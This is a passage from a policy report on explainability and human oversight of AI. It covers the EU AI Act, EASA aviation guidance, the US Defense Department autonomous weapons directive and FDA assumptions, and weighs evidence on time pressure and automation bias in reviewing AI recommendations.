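Article 86 applies after a decision. People significantly affected by certain high-risk systems can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A dispatch centre might be able to explain a decision clearly to a patient a month later, even if the dispatcher saw only a coloured mark beside the patient's name when making it.

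Articles 13 and 14 don't apply yet. The original start dates for high-risk systems were 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products (European Commission, 2025). The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU amending law, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

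### Explanations for pilots and air traffic controllers

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines explainability as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results, with "the appropriate level of detail and with appropriate timing". It distinguishes explanations for users, such as pilots and controllers, from explanations for designers and auditors, who have more time and need different details.

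The definition doesn't set a number of words or seconds, which is sensible because the right amount varies so much. A controller choosing between two routes ten minutes ahead could read a short reason on the screen, but a pilot must respond to "Climb, climb" within five seconds, so that instruction should be explained during training.

In a 2026 paper on its approach to AI, EASA says the level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context". It also says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that people need a workable role, with training, alerts, and ways to override the system and recover from its mistakes.

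EASA is still developing its guidance. After a concept paper on machine learning, it proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It published the proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them as a team, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

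EASA's definition concerns how an application produces its results, but a hurried user may benefit more from a fact that helps them check the answer. In the Überlingen collision, one such fact was that the other aircraft was descending.

### Human judgment in the US weapons directive

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires that weapons that can select or attack targets with some independence be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association noted that the directive, like the version it replaced, doesn't clarify which levels are appropriate.

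The directive requires technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Under this requirement, some people must be able to explain the technology, but the system need not give an operator its reasons for selecting a particular target.

The display must be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by showing which actions they need to take and which the system will take. An operator could understand this and still not know that the target information was ten years old.

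The directive also doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons, so it may not cover software that only recommends targets, as Maven reportedly did in the war with Iran.

Senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before its formal development and again before its use. The department exempts some supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships against time-critical attacks, as long as the systems target objects such as missiles and not people. The exception is narrow, and delay could be fatal when a missile is approaching. Urgency therefore spares some weapons an extra review, although it is a reason to regulate medical software more. These weapons must still undergo realistic tests, which may protect people better than a last-second explanation.

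The policy may be changing. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, but it is unclear whether the department has issued one. The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April but did not publish the new version. It envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report.

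According to the doctrine, a human currently initiates the action. Nothing happens in that case if the reviewer runs out of time, whereas an action initiated by the AI may go ahead unless the reviewer stops it in time. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but a witness at September's congressional hearing argued that an approval button doesn't prove that a person is in control.

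### Does too little time prevent review?

The FDA's assumption about urgent decisions has reasonable support. In the hotel-review experiment, time pressure cancelled the benefit of written rationales. In the alien-medicine experiment, it raised overreliance when people saw the advice first. However, neither experiment involved medical professionals.

Professionals in a hurry don't necessarily accept a recommendation, though the FDA may be right that they can't review its basis. Wrong advice misled pathologists no more often with a countdown than without one, and clinicians using the trauma display usually kept a correct answer when the recommendation was wrong. Both groups could compare the advice with their own judgment instead of reviewing the software's reasons.

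The assumption is weaker when decisions take longer. The FDA treats sepsis alarm software as supporting time-critical decisions, yet clinicians checked TREWS alerts by examining the patient. They skipped the starred reasons partly because they were busy, but also because they didn't expect the reasons to change their decisions. The software would still need regulation, because a missed case of sepsis can be fatal.

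### Does displaying a rationale ensure review?

The evidence is much weaker for the opposite assumption, that professionals with enough time and information will review a recommendation properly. The FDA makes this assumption in its examples of exempt software, where it expects the user to have "sufficient time and training" to assess the guidelines or studies behind the advice. But in experiments without a deadline, explanations often led people to accept more advice without making them better at rejecting wrong advice.

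Understandable explanations don't solve the problem either. Schröppel's participants found the new format easier to use but were no better at judging the solutions. A developer could therefore make a system's output easier to interpret, as Articles 13 and 14 require, without helping anyone catch its errors.

Telling people about automation bias may not help much. The ten clinicians in Pavia knew that some predictions would be wrong, yet they agreed with most of the wrong ones. They had no training in resisting automation bias, so the study doesn't show that such training would fail.

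The rules have better support where they lead designers to show something the user can check, such as the routes drawn in the large mazes. The FDA's recommendation to point out unexpected inputs could have a similar effect, but none of the experiments tested such a warning with clinicians under a deadline.

Regulators could ask developers to measure the effect directly. Developers would plant errors in realistic cases, such as a blood-pressure reading from the wrong cuff, and count how many users caught them in the time they would have at work. The weapons directive already requires realistic operational testing, and Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system. Either requirement could include such a test, but neither says how many wrong recommendations people must catch or how quickly.
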